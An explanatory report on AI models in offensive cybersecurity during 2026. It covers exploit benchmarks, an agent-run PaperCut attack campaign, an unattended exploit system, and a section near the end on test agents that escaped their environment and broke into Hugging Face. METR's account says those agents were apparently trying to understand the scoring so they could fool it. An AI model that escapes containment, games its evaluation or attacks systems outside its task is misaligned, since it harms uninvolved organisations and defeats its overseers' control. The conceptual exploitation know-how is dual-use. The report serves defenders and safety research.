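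The evidence therefore suggests that a few break-ins succeeded and a very large number of attempts failed. The total could still rise, because organisations often confirm intrusions only weeks or months later. Hacktron, a security company, attributes the low number partly to the need to adapt the exploit to each target. It gave five AI models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to an isolated copy of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The other three, which anyone can download and run without a provider's supervision, all failed. The test covered only one target, but it suggests that in October an attacker without access to the leading commercial models still needed considerable skill.

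### A criminal zero-day

The PHP2Shell researchers reported what they found, but criminals kept another flaw for themselves. On 11 May 2026 Google's threat researchers said that several well-known criminal groups had been planning a mass attack with a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. The exploit got past two-factor authentication, the extra check (often a code sent to a phone) that a system makes after it accepts a password. The criminals still needed working logins to use it. Google informed the tool's developers and believes it may have stopped the attack before it started.

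The flaw was a logic error. A developer had coded a condition under which the system would trust the user and skip the second check. The error caused no crash and let no harmful input through, so fuzzers and code analysers would probably have missed it. Google's researchers consider language models good at finding this kind of contradiction.

Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model both to find the flaw and to build the exploit. Its published evidence comes from the exploit's code. The script contained detailed help menus, a severity score that a model had apparently made up, and many explanatory comments like those in tutorials. Its layout was also unusually tidy. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot for the code. The flaw was a logic error,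 which fits Google's conclusion, but human experts find those too. Google may also have evidence that it didn't publish.

### Flaws found, confirmed and fixed

OpenAI started Patch the Planet, the programme behind Calif's audit, in June 2026 with the security company Trail of Bits. It aims to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse), and more than 30 projects have agreed to take part. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in 19 projects in the first week, along with 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and 51 issues (reports filed with the maintainers). Many more findings were still confidential. Not every bug is a security flaw, and a pull request becomes a fix only if a maintainer accepts it, so the number of vulnerabilities fixed that week could be well below 64.

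OpenAI has also reported exploitable flaws in web browsers, which large companies maintain and attackers have studied for decades. The Hacker News (2026) lists five in the part of Google Chrome that runs websites' code, ten in Apple's Safari, and one in Mozilla's Firefox. Anthropic's counterpart to Patch the Planet is Project Glasswing. In its best-known claim, quoted by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos identified "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", including some in every major operating system and browser. Without matching numbers for how many of these flaws the software's owners confirmed and repaired, readers can learn little from this count of discoveries about how much safer anyone is.

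The PHP project's own figures show how many reports a security team can have to check for each flaw it confirms. Between July 2026 and the post-mortem, its security team published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated an earlier report or could not be reproduced. That is at least six such reports for each published flaw. The figures don't show how many of these reports AI systems produced. But a plausible false report is now very easy to write, while checking one still takes an expert's time. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee, Barron herself, and 14 contractors who mostly work part-time. She says the project receives nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year ago but doesn't have twice as many contributors.

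Patch the Planet tries to reduce this burden by having engineers check findings before maintainers see them. According to Techzine, participants include Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool cURL and a prominent critic of the flood of AI-generated reports. His participation suggests that he objects more to unchecked reports than to AI searches. The checking still takes skilled labour, though. Trail of Bits assigned its entire security research organisation to the programme's opening phase, and few volunteer projects could arrange that much help themselves.

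### Searching first

AI companies argue that defenders can benefit from these abilities if they act quickly. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, urges organisations to improve their security now because models increasingly make old weaknesses easier to find and exploit. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* makes the same case. Their argument is that the most capable models reach vetted defenders first, which gives defenders a chance to find and repair old flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

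PHP2Shell supports part of this argument. Researchers reported the flaws, the PHP team had a fix ready, and Cloudflare's filters were running before the official release. Nobody has confirmed that an attack succeeded before then. Defenders also had advantages that criminals lack, such as help from PHP's developers and from companies that filter much of the web's traffic.

Austin found possible attacks two days into the audit, but the fix came out 71 days after Calif's first report. By Wiz's timeline, its agent found the same flaws 18 days after Austin did. If two companies could find them independently within a month, a third party could have done so during the repair and told nobody. Finding flaws helps defenders only once the fix reaches the machines that need it, and the patch window begins only after those 71 days. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full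 GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself says models now find flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

Keeping quiet about the flaws would have protected the web only until somebody less scrupulous found them. Tom's Hardware objects that they might have stayed harmless if nobody had used AI to exploit them. That would be a good reason to leave them alone if only careful researchers could use such models, but Austin says that his tools were within reach of ordinary people, and Google's report in May suggests that criminals were already using AI to look for flaws. The objection is stronger when applied to the pace of discovery. If a programme finds flaws faster than maintainers can repair them, the number of dangerous secrets grows, and in October a secret shared among many companies leaked two days early.

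More money for repairs would help. Barron describes PHP as "incredibly under-funded". MeriTalk reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak security tools, aimed at organisations that protect essential services but have few security resources. Such tools can draft and test patches as well as find flaws. But the PHP repair stalled for two years because people couldn't agree which drawbacks to accept, and access to a model would not have settled that disagreement.

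Defenders' prospects also depend on how many old flaws remain. Jake Williams of the security company Hunter Strategy told WIRED that more long-lived bugs will surface, but that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". If he is right, a few hard years of repairs could make old programs much safer. PHP does not seem to have reached that point. Months before PHP2Shell, Calif's *MAD Bugs* described another serious flaw in the language, which was 21 years old. Two days after the October fix, Cloudflare reported a related flaw that affected fully updated versions. The PHP team considered it unlikely to matter in practice because it requires an unusual configuration, and left the repair for the next regular release. This time the team also told website owners which setting to switch off in the meantime.

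## Turning a flaw into a working attack before the fix is installed

Many flaws at first let an attacker crash a program but not control it. Suppose the clinic's booking software sets aside memory for a twenty-character name but copies in however many characters the visitor types. A name of two hundred characters spills into the neighbouring memory and overwrites whatever the program kept there. The program then reads nonsense instead of its own data, and the operating system shuts it down. Patients can't book until somebody restarts the software, but nobody has seen their records.

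### From a crash to control

To do more than crash the program, an attacker has to control the spill precisely enough to change one chosen piece of data and leave the rest intact. The attacker usually also has to learn where things are in memory, often by getting the program to send back more data than it should. An attacker who can reliably read and write the program's memory can then change one of the addresses that tell the processor which instructions to run next. After that, the attacker's commands run with the program's permissions. If those permissions are narrow, the attacker needs another flaw to get beyond them.

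*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went through these stages. It started with five lines of code that crashed a developers' test version of V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs websites' JavaScript programs. In the ordinary version, the same lines caused only a harmless error. GPT-5.4 found the cause of the crash and a variation that made the ordinary version read past the end of a piece of data. It used this to learn where the program kept things in memory, then to read any part of that memory, and finally to run a command it wasn't allowed to run. The researchers had switched off several standard protections beforehand. When they switched these back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer take control.

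Such protections leave the flaw in place but make the later stages of an attack harder, so it is more likely to end in a crash. With a randomised memory layout, a program's code and data sit at different addresses each time it starts, so an address that worked on one machine is useless on the next. A stack canary is a secret value stored next to the address the program will return to when it finishes a task. A spill that reaches the address also changes the secret value, and the program stops when it detects the change.

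Browsers and operating systems add isolation. V8 keeps a website's data in an isolated area of memory and refers to things outside it by their position in a table, so corrupted data can't point just anywhere. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that controls what every other program may do, also loads at a random address. Administrators can block ordinary programs from using some of the kernel's features, so attackers can reach fewer of its flaws.

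Other flaws, such as the missing check on the clinic's cancellation page, require none of these stages. An attacker can exploit them with one ordinary request, and randomising the memory doesn't prevent this.

### What ExploitGym measured

ExploitGym, published in May 2026, tests whether AI agents can turn an input that triggers a flaw into control of the software. It contains 898 vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed: 520 in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. The researchers withhold the fix, although an attacker working on an n-day would have it.

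Each agent had one attempt at each flaw, lasting up to two hours. OpenAI and Anthropic switched off the filters that normally block such requests to their models. In the main test, the researchers also switched off the targets' protections.

An attempt counted only if it passed two checks. First, the agent had to submit a secret code held by the target, which it could read only by running unauthorised commands. A second AI agent then examined the record of the attempt to decide whether the first had used the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 submitted 210 correct codes, of which 120 counted, and Claude Mythos Preview submitted 226, of which 157 counted. In the other cases the agents had broken in by another route, often because they had noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one. The counted totals therefore understate how often the agents took control of a target.

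The second check was fairly reliable. On 58 attempts that human experts had also judged, GPT-5.5 matched the experts' verdicts every time and Claude Opus 4.6 matched them 56 times, wrongly accepting the other two attempts. Only Claude Opus 4.6 judged the Mythos attempts, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

The researchers then repeated the successful attempts with the standard protections on.

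| Software | Flaws | Mythos Preview, protections off | Mythos Preview, protections on | GPT-5.5, protections off | GPT-5.5, protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. They cut GPT-5.4's exploits from 54 to three and the other four models' to zero. On these numbers, decades-old defences still stop most attacks by the best agents of early 2026, but those agents could get around them often enough to matter.

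These models were probably somewhat more capable than the benchmark measured. The researchers repeated only the tasks that an agent had already solved, and a second attempt at the others might have succeeded. When given six hours, Mythos Preview also kept solving new tasks well after the first two. Nobody knows the highest possible score, since some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. The benchmark includes no Windows, iOS or Android targets.

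GPT-5.5 solved nothing when it was given the standard instructions and OpenAI's usual filters were on. The filters stopped 88% of its attempts before it used any tools. But the filters protect the clinic only from attackers who get their model through OpenAI.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a different test, ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and gives credit for each stage between a crash and full control. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview, with occasional hints from a person, reached full control on 21 of them and GPT-5.5 on two. Without hints, Mythos Preview's average score barely fell. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits*, David Brumley of Bugcrowd, the security company that helped launch the test, warned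 against extending the result to other software. Experts have audited Chrome for years, and a web application is a very different target. It may well be an easier one, since many of its flaws don't involve memory.

OpenAI has since published higher ExploitGym scores from its own runs, but they are hard to compare with the originals. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives OpenAI's June scores as 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. GPT-5.5 had scored 13.4% in Wang and colleagues' test. In November, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gave 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-5.6 Cyber is unlikely to be worse than GPT-5.5-Cyber, so OpenAI may have changed the test conditions between June and November. The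 rise from 32.1% to 48.5% is the safest comparison, because both figures come from the same announcement.

OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws. In May the best agent had managed 22, though from a set of only 193. Without the number of flaws that GPT-6 Cyber attempted, its success rate can't be calculated. OpenAI also tests whether the model leaves alone a service outside its assignment. This is relevant because the July intrusion at Hugging Face arose during an ExploitGym run. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone in 99.93% of tests.

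### What a published fix gives away

Anyone who compares the clinic's old cancellation page with the repaired one can see the added check and guess what an attacker could do without it. Software makers sometimes hold back the technical details of a flaw to give customers time to install the fix, but the fix contains most of what an attacker needs. The attacker still has to work out how to reach the flaw and, if it involves memory, how to turn a crash into control of the program.

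Language models suit this work because it requires much less reading than searching for a zero-day, according to the Hindustan Times account of Google's November 2026 threat report. The model mainly needs the old code, the new code and the maker's notes on what changed.

### PaperCut, day by day

On 27 August 2026 the Australian company PaperCut warned that attackers were breaking into servers that ran its print-management software, which universities, companies and governments use to control and charge for printing. The flaw was still unidentified when Zorz (2026) reported the warning in *Unknown PaperCut NG/MF vulnerability is under active attack*. PaperCut had no fix to offer, so it told customers to cut the servers off from the public internet. Greig (2026), in *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks*, reported that a university's security team had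 supplied the information that let PaperCut reproduce the attack.

The attackers were combining two zero-days. One let a visitor without a password carry out an administrator's actions before the server had finished checking permissions. The other let anyone who could change certain settings make the server load and run code of their choice. Xakep's *Хакеры атакуют 0-day-уязвимости в PaperCut* (2026) reports that PaperCut released a fix on 28 August and a second one later that day, after researchers had found several ways around the first. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) reports that by 30 August PaperCut had seen intruders explore customers' networks and install ordinary remote-support programs so that they could come back.

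A much larger attack began on 31 August. GreyNoise, a company that monitors malicious internet traffic, reconstructed its timeline. At 14:44 UTC an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, opened an empty workspace. They downloaded PaperCut's advisory and the versions of its software from before and after the fix, and searched for published exploits. About an hour later, AI agents were comparing the versions and developing exploits. At 16:04 the system prompted the attacker for permission to continue. By 16:26 it had a list of 1,005 possible targets. The attacker also built a private copy of a vulnerable network to practise on. At 18:39, just under four hours after the start, the exploit worked on a real server in Australia.

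At 08:30 on 1 September, hundreds of agents started the main campaign. They broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. When a bug interrupted the work that afternoon, the system found and fixed it automatically. By the end of the day, the attacker had broken into more than 223 servers. By the afternoon of 2 September, the total was at least 440, at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The agents stole credentials from 280 of these servers but gained control of the whole network at only 12 organisations.

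The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the filters that stopped GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym had no effect. A DeepSeek model failed in Hacktron's PHP2Shell test even with a working exploit to copy. PaperCut was probably easier because its flaws involved permissions and settings, so the agents could skip the difficult stages of controlling memory.

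AI was not the only reason the attacker moved quickly. The attacker had the fix to study and may have used other people's published analysis. Conventional scripts can also attack hundreds of servers in minutes once someone has written an exploit. The agents contributed more clearly by doing connected jobs that would otherwise have occupied several people, from comparing the versions to repairing their own tools and following up inside each network. They also made mistakes, and 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on the attacker's list of 28 to avoid.

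A Cloudflare filter stopped the agents at one target. The campaign depended on finding servers that were open to the internet, and PaperCut had told customers four days earlier to prevent that exposure.

### An attack system that ran unattended

The PaperCut attacker chose the target and approved at least one step. In November, Google described a system it called exploit_agent, which apparently didn't need a person to make either decision. Google's researchers found it on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human*, the system used several language models, including some that ran locally. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after patch announcements, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it. Google had not previously seen attackers with such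 a system.

The server also held data stolen from victims. Other scripts on it could guess passwords, explore a victim's network and install webshells, which are hidden back doors on web servers. One script could remove webshells that rival attackers had left. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian. The records suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

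NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many organisations were affected or who ran the system. Google also did not establish that any exploit written by exploit_agent led to the data theft. The operator could have obtained the data with the password-guessing scripts instead. The configuration file labelled the system a "pilot", so it may have been an early trial.

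Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, went further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, saying that the attackers had automated the whole process, including exploitation to gain unauthorised access to organisations. If so, some of the attacks presumably worked, but Google has not published a case that outsiders could check. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more cautious, telling the same publication that the system was set up to reach an "attempted break-in". There is good evidence that somebody built and ran such a system, but the evidence that it broke into anything is much weaker than for PaperCut.

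### Google's monthly counts

Google also counts the zero-days that attackers exploit. It found an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month between January and August 2026, with 22 in August alone. If the average of 11 includes August, the other seven months averaged a little over nine, only slightly more than in 2025, so August accounts for a lot of the increase. August's count could be the start of a trend or a coincidence.

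The counts don't show what caused the rise. They include only detected zero-days, so they can increase when detection improves. August's total presumably includes the two PaperCut flaws, but GreyNoise's evidence of AI use concerns an attacker who arrived after the fix, so it doesn't show how the first attackers found the flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed a criminal group's zero-day exploit to AI in May, as the previous section described. But implementation errors probably interfered with its use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). So that exploit may not be in a count of successful attacks.

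IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that the numbers of exploits and published flaws both nearly doubled between January and August, while zero-days rose more slowly. We would expect this pattern if AI helps attackers more with n-days than with zero-days. We would also expect it if defenders used AI to find and publish more flaws, since attackers would then have more to work with. The totals alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

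### How long the patch window lasts

Attackers were often early even before these cases. GreyNoise cites the 2026 edition of M-Trends, the annual report of Google's Mandiant, as finding that the mean time to exploit a flaw had become negative, meaning that attacks began, on average, before defenders had a fix. The average can mislead, because a few zero-days that attackers used for months can outweigh many flaws exploited later. The security company VulnCheck found that 29% of the flaws known to have been attacked in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were published. For the other 71%, a quick enough update could still have helped.

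AI probably did not cause most of that. Mandiant wrote in the same edition of M-Trends that it did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. In 2026, agents seem to have shortened the time an attacker needs after a fix appears. Researchers using AI had working PaperCut exploits within a day of disclosure, according to Hindustan Times, and GreyNoise's attacker, starting from an empty workspace, needed less than four hours.

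Official advice now gives defenders a similar timescale. In May, India's cyber-security agency, CERT-In, asked organisations to fix flaws under active attack on internet-facing systems "within 12 hours where feasible". In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised patching within hours, as reported in Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. A clinic whose technician comes once a week could miss CERT-In's target by six and a half days.

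Larger organisations are often slow too. When the agents' main PaperCut campaign began, four days after the first fix, hundreds of servers were still open to attack. The security company Huntress found that 47% of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations it tracks ran version 23 or older, which received no fix. Their owners first had to move to a newer version, which is a bigger job than installing a patch.

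Defenders also lose time to exploits that don't work. In the days after the PHP2Shell fix, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online, most of them probably written with AI. Security teams had to test each one while they watched for real attacks. Google says some attackers who rely on language models have also had to deal with invented details and even targets that don't exist. But an attacker can discard a bad exploit after one failed attempt, while a defender who wrongly dismisses a working one may lose control of a server.

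### Shortening the window

Automatic updates install a fix without waiting for a person to notice it. They are the obvious choice for phones, laptops and a clinic with no technical staff. The owner of an important server may prefer to test a fix first in case it breaks something. A fix can also be incomplete, as PaperCut's first one was. Updates can't help a device whose maker has stopped supplying them. According to Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, older models without update support accounted for most of the failures in October's cyberattacks on French supermarkets.

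No update could have stopped the first PaperCut attackers either, because they arrived before the fix. Taking the server off the public internet would have kept out both them and the later agents. The clinic has to keep its booking page public so patients can reach it, but it can take the page where staff administer the site off the public internet.

Memory-safe languages would remove many flaws. In C, the language of the Linux kernel and much other old software, programmers have to make sure that data stays within the space set aside for it. A language such as Java or Rust normally checks this automatically, so a two-hundred-character name can't overwrite the data next to it. CISA has urged developers to avoid memory-safety flaws, and the US military research agency DARPA has a programme called TRACTOR to replace old C code, according to IT Brew's *Google’s ‘Big Sleep’ AI agent finds a zero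 day* (2024). ExploitGym's ordinary programs are mostly in C and C++, and their flaws are memory-safety flaws.

PaperCut shows the limit of that approach. Its software is already written in Java, but the language could not ensure that the server checked permissions before acting or refused to load unsafe code.

AI systems can also write fixes. Google's CodeMender drafts a fix, tests it, and uses a second model to check that the change doesn't break anything else. By October 2025 it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, according to The Hacker News' *Google's New AI Doesn't Just Find Vulnerabilities* (2025). GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox and proposed patches to Mozilla's developers, who have released fixes for many of the flaws. These tools bring fixes out sooner, but each fix also opens a new patch window on every machine still running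 the old version. If AI systems produce fixes faster than owners install them, attackers will have more n-days to choose from.

A flaw that developers repair before they release the software has no patch window. Google's Big Sleep agent found such a flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, told IT Brew that he saw language models as an important tool for finding flaws before release. Developers have their program's complete source code, while outsiders searching a commercial product such as Windows do not. Checks before release can protect the next version of a program, but not copies already in use, such as those on print servers that still run PaperCut 23.

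## Moving from one stolen login to control of an organisation

The agents in the PaperCut campaign broke into servers at 395 organisations but took control of the whole network at only 12 of them, about 3%. A first break-in often gives an intruder little of value. A print server holds print jobs, and the receptionist's account at the clinic shows the appointment calendar. An intruder who wants to get the billing records or lock everybody out still has to reach other machines and accounts.

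### After the foothold

An intruder who has a receptionist's password first finds out which other machines are on the network, which of them the account can reach, and who administers them. The intruder then searches for more credentials. The browser may have saved some passwords, an old email may contain the login for the billing system, and a script may include the key to the nightly backups. The intruder tries each one to see which systems it gives access to.

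An ordinary account can't do much, so the intruder also tries to gain an administrator's wider permissions, called privileges, for example by finding an administrator's credential or exploiting a flaw in the machine's operating system. With those privileges the intruder can log in to the billing server, search it for more credentials, and move on again. This continues until the intruder reaches the goal, such as copying patients' records, or someone at the clinic notices.

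Much of this is hard for the computers involved to distinguish from ordinary work, because they treat whoever holds a valid credential as its owner. Thieves exploited this long before AI agents existed. Agents could make it more damaging, because an agent can read every file on a machine in search of keys and try each key within minutes, while a person might give up after a few folders.

### The arithmetic of a long attack

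A long intrusion can fail at any step. If the steps are independent, an agent that completes each one 95% of the time would finish a 32-step attack about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 70% per step, it would finish about once in 90,000 attempts.

Retries greatly raise an agent's chance of completing an attack. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each try at a step and can make *k* tries, it completes the step with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An agent with a 70% chance of success per try would almost certainly fail a 32-step attack if it had only one try at each step. With three tries, it has a 97.3% chance of completing each step and about a 42% chance of completing the whole attack (0.973³²).

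A real intruder can't always retry freely, because a failed login or a crashed program may alert a defender. The table adds a chance that each failed try exposes the intruder and ends the attack.

| Success per try | Tries allowed per step | Chance that a failed try leads to discovery | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | Not relevant | 19% |
| 70% | 1 | Not relevant | 0.001% |
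| 70% | 3 | 0% | 42% |
| 70% | 3 | 10% | 14% |
| 70% | 3 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 70% | Unlimited | 10% | 26% |

If defenders catch only one in ten of the agent's failures, its chance of success falls from 42% to 14%. Even if the agent could keep trying indefinitely, that chance would rise only to 26%.

The steps of a real attack are not independent, so an agent may succeed more or less often than the assumption of independence implies. Suppose an agent can complete all 32 steps on 95% of networks and none on the rest. Its success rate at each step is still 95%, but it finishes 95% of attacks instead of the 19% expected if the steps were independent. Retries may help less than expected because they can fail for the same reason each time. For example, an agent that doesn't know how to get past a certain kind of login page will probably fail on the third try too. Steps also differ in difficulty, and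 a single step with a 5% chance of success limits the whole attack to 5%, however easy the others are. But a network usually offers more than one route, and an intruder who finds an administrator's password left in a folder they can open may be able to skip ten steps.

### The Last Ones

Claude Mythos completed a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May.

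If the steps were equally hard and independent, those results would correspond to success rates of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step, so small gains in reliability can double the share of attacks that an agent finishes. With only ten runs, though, two equally good versions would produce a gap this large in the newer one's favour about one time in eight. In December, Fakti reported that an OpenAI model had solved what the outlet called Britain's toughest cyber test.

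The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent was not penalised for setting off alerts. This matches the third row of the table, where failed attempts use up only time and computing power. The results are good evidence that the best models can connect many different steps without help, but much weaker evidence that they could do so against a company whose staff watch for intruders.

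### AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that includes some of those defences. It has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, most of them decoys that play no part in the intended attack. An agent starts with only the address of an entry point. It has to get in, find its way between separate parts of the network and take over as many machines as it can within 500 actions and two hours. Some networks have antivirus software or honeypots. In others, another AI agent defends the network and reacts to suspicious behaviour such as repeated failed logins.

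The best of six agents, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, completed 31.7% of these tasks on average, and 46.3% when the researchers told it about the network's layout and specific weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15.0%, not counting 12 runs in which it refused to attack. The scoring software checks for a marker file on each machine, so these percentages measure progress through the networks, not the share of networks an agent fully controlled. A separate set of tasks covered the break-in itself, with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of them without hints.

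Retrying also helped less than it would have if the attempts had been independent. Liu and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at each task. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 31.7% chance of success on every attempt, it would have completed about 68% of the tasks at least once. It completed only 43.9%, evidently because some tasks were beyond its ability.

In one failure, the agents broke into a company's internal wiki, which contained credentials for the system where programmers kept their code. A human intruder would have searched the wiki for credentials, but none of the agents did so systematically, and they missed the rest of the attack route. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, failed in the same way. Agents also spent many actions on machines with no exploitable weakness.

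GPT-5.5 did much better on another network. It recovered an administrator's credentials from a database, used them to enter a second part of the network, and found a key there that gave it full control of a machine. It then reached a third part but failed to get the last credential it needed.

When antivirus software deleted the agents' tools, the agents rewrote them until they worked. But they also repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in logs, which would have given a real company's defenders several chances to stop them. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents cannot yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. However, they tested models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced, under a two-hour limit, and the benchmark leaves out phishing, Windows company networks and cloud permissions. A more persistent model with several days to work might do better, as one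 real case suggests.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym got out of their test environment and reached the public internet. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

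On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It checked that the accounts could upload files, then posted the credentials on a message board the agents had improvised. Early the next day an agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to expose some of their secrets while processing it. About eleven and a half hours later, agents used another flaw to run a command on one of those servers.

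The agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the servers that process datasets for the site. They gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They also found a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, the groups of machines that run its software. According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access to several clusters.

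Hugging Face had made that last stage much too easy. The security vendor Anzenna explains in *The agent was cheating on a test* that several clusters shared one identity with full administrator rights. By taking on that identity, the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second. This corresponds to the case in the chain arithmetic where one password saves an intruder ten steps.

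According to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. They acknowledged that a skilled person could have found and used the same flaws, according to Willison's (2026) summary. The main difference was speed, since agents could test many more routes and quickly replace those that failed.

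### Seven hundred agents and a message board

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents worked together. METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work.

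Sharing results makes a long attack much easier to finish. If 700 agents each have a 1% chance of completing a step, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. The successful agent can post its result so that the others continue from there. The group would finish 32 steps about 97% of the time, whereas one agent working alone at 1% per step would essentially never finish. The real group had less of an advantage because its agents weren't all working on the same step and probably shared many weaknesses, since they ran on only two models.

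The investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face's investigators believed that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as trying to find answers online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had unsolvable tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them.

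METR's explanation rests on better evidence about motive than Hugging Face's, because METR's reviewers had about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have. But the reviewers relied heavily on AI agents to read those records, and they describe such agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, though METR says that it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. On either account, nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some took part after recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task.

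### What the agents reached

The agents obtained keys to Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts, code storage and staff messaging system. They downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*).

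Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site. The company also checked its published software packages and found them clean. However, the agents did make changes elsewhere. They started their own programs inside Hugging Face's clusters, and on 13 July they changed a private code repository and submitted the change for inclusion in the company's software, but it was never included.

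The damage was limited partly because the agents were pursuing a fairly specific goal. A criminal group with the same keys could have stolen customers' private models or demanded a ransom. The intrusion is therefore better evidence of how far agents can get than of how much harm a deliberate attack would do.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Hugging Face's own monitoring picked up the intrusion. Its software, which uses language models to sort real warnings from routine ones, connected the signals correctly but did not page anyone, according to Anzenna. The agents had entered the production systems on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

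OpenAI took longer to realise that the agents were its own. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research network, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They repaired it, and cyber tests resumed two days later. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack with its tests only on 20 July, after another internal alert.

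OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which AI systems read the agents' reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI made this judgement after learning the details of the incident. The alert of 27 June had also reached people, who didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test.

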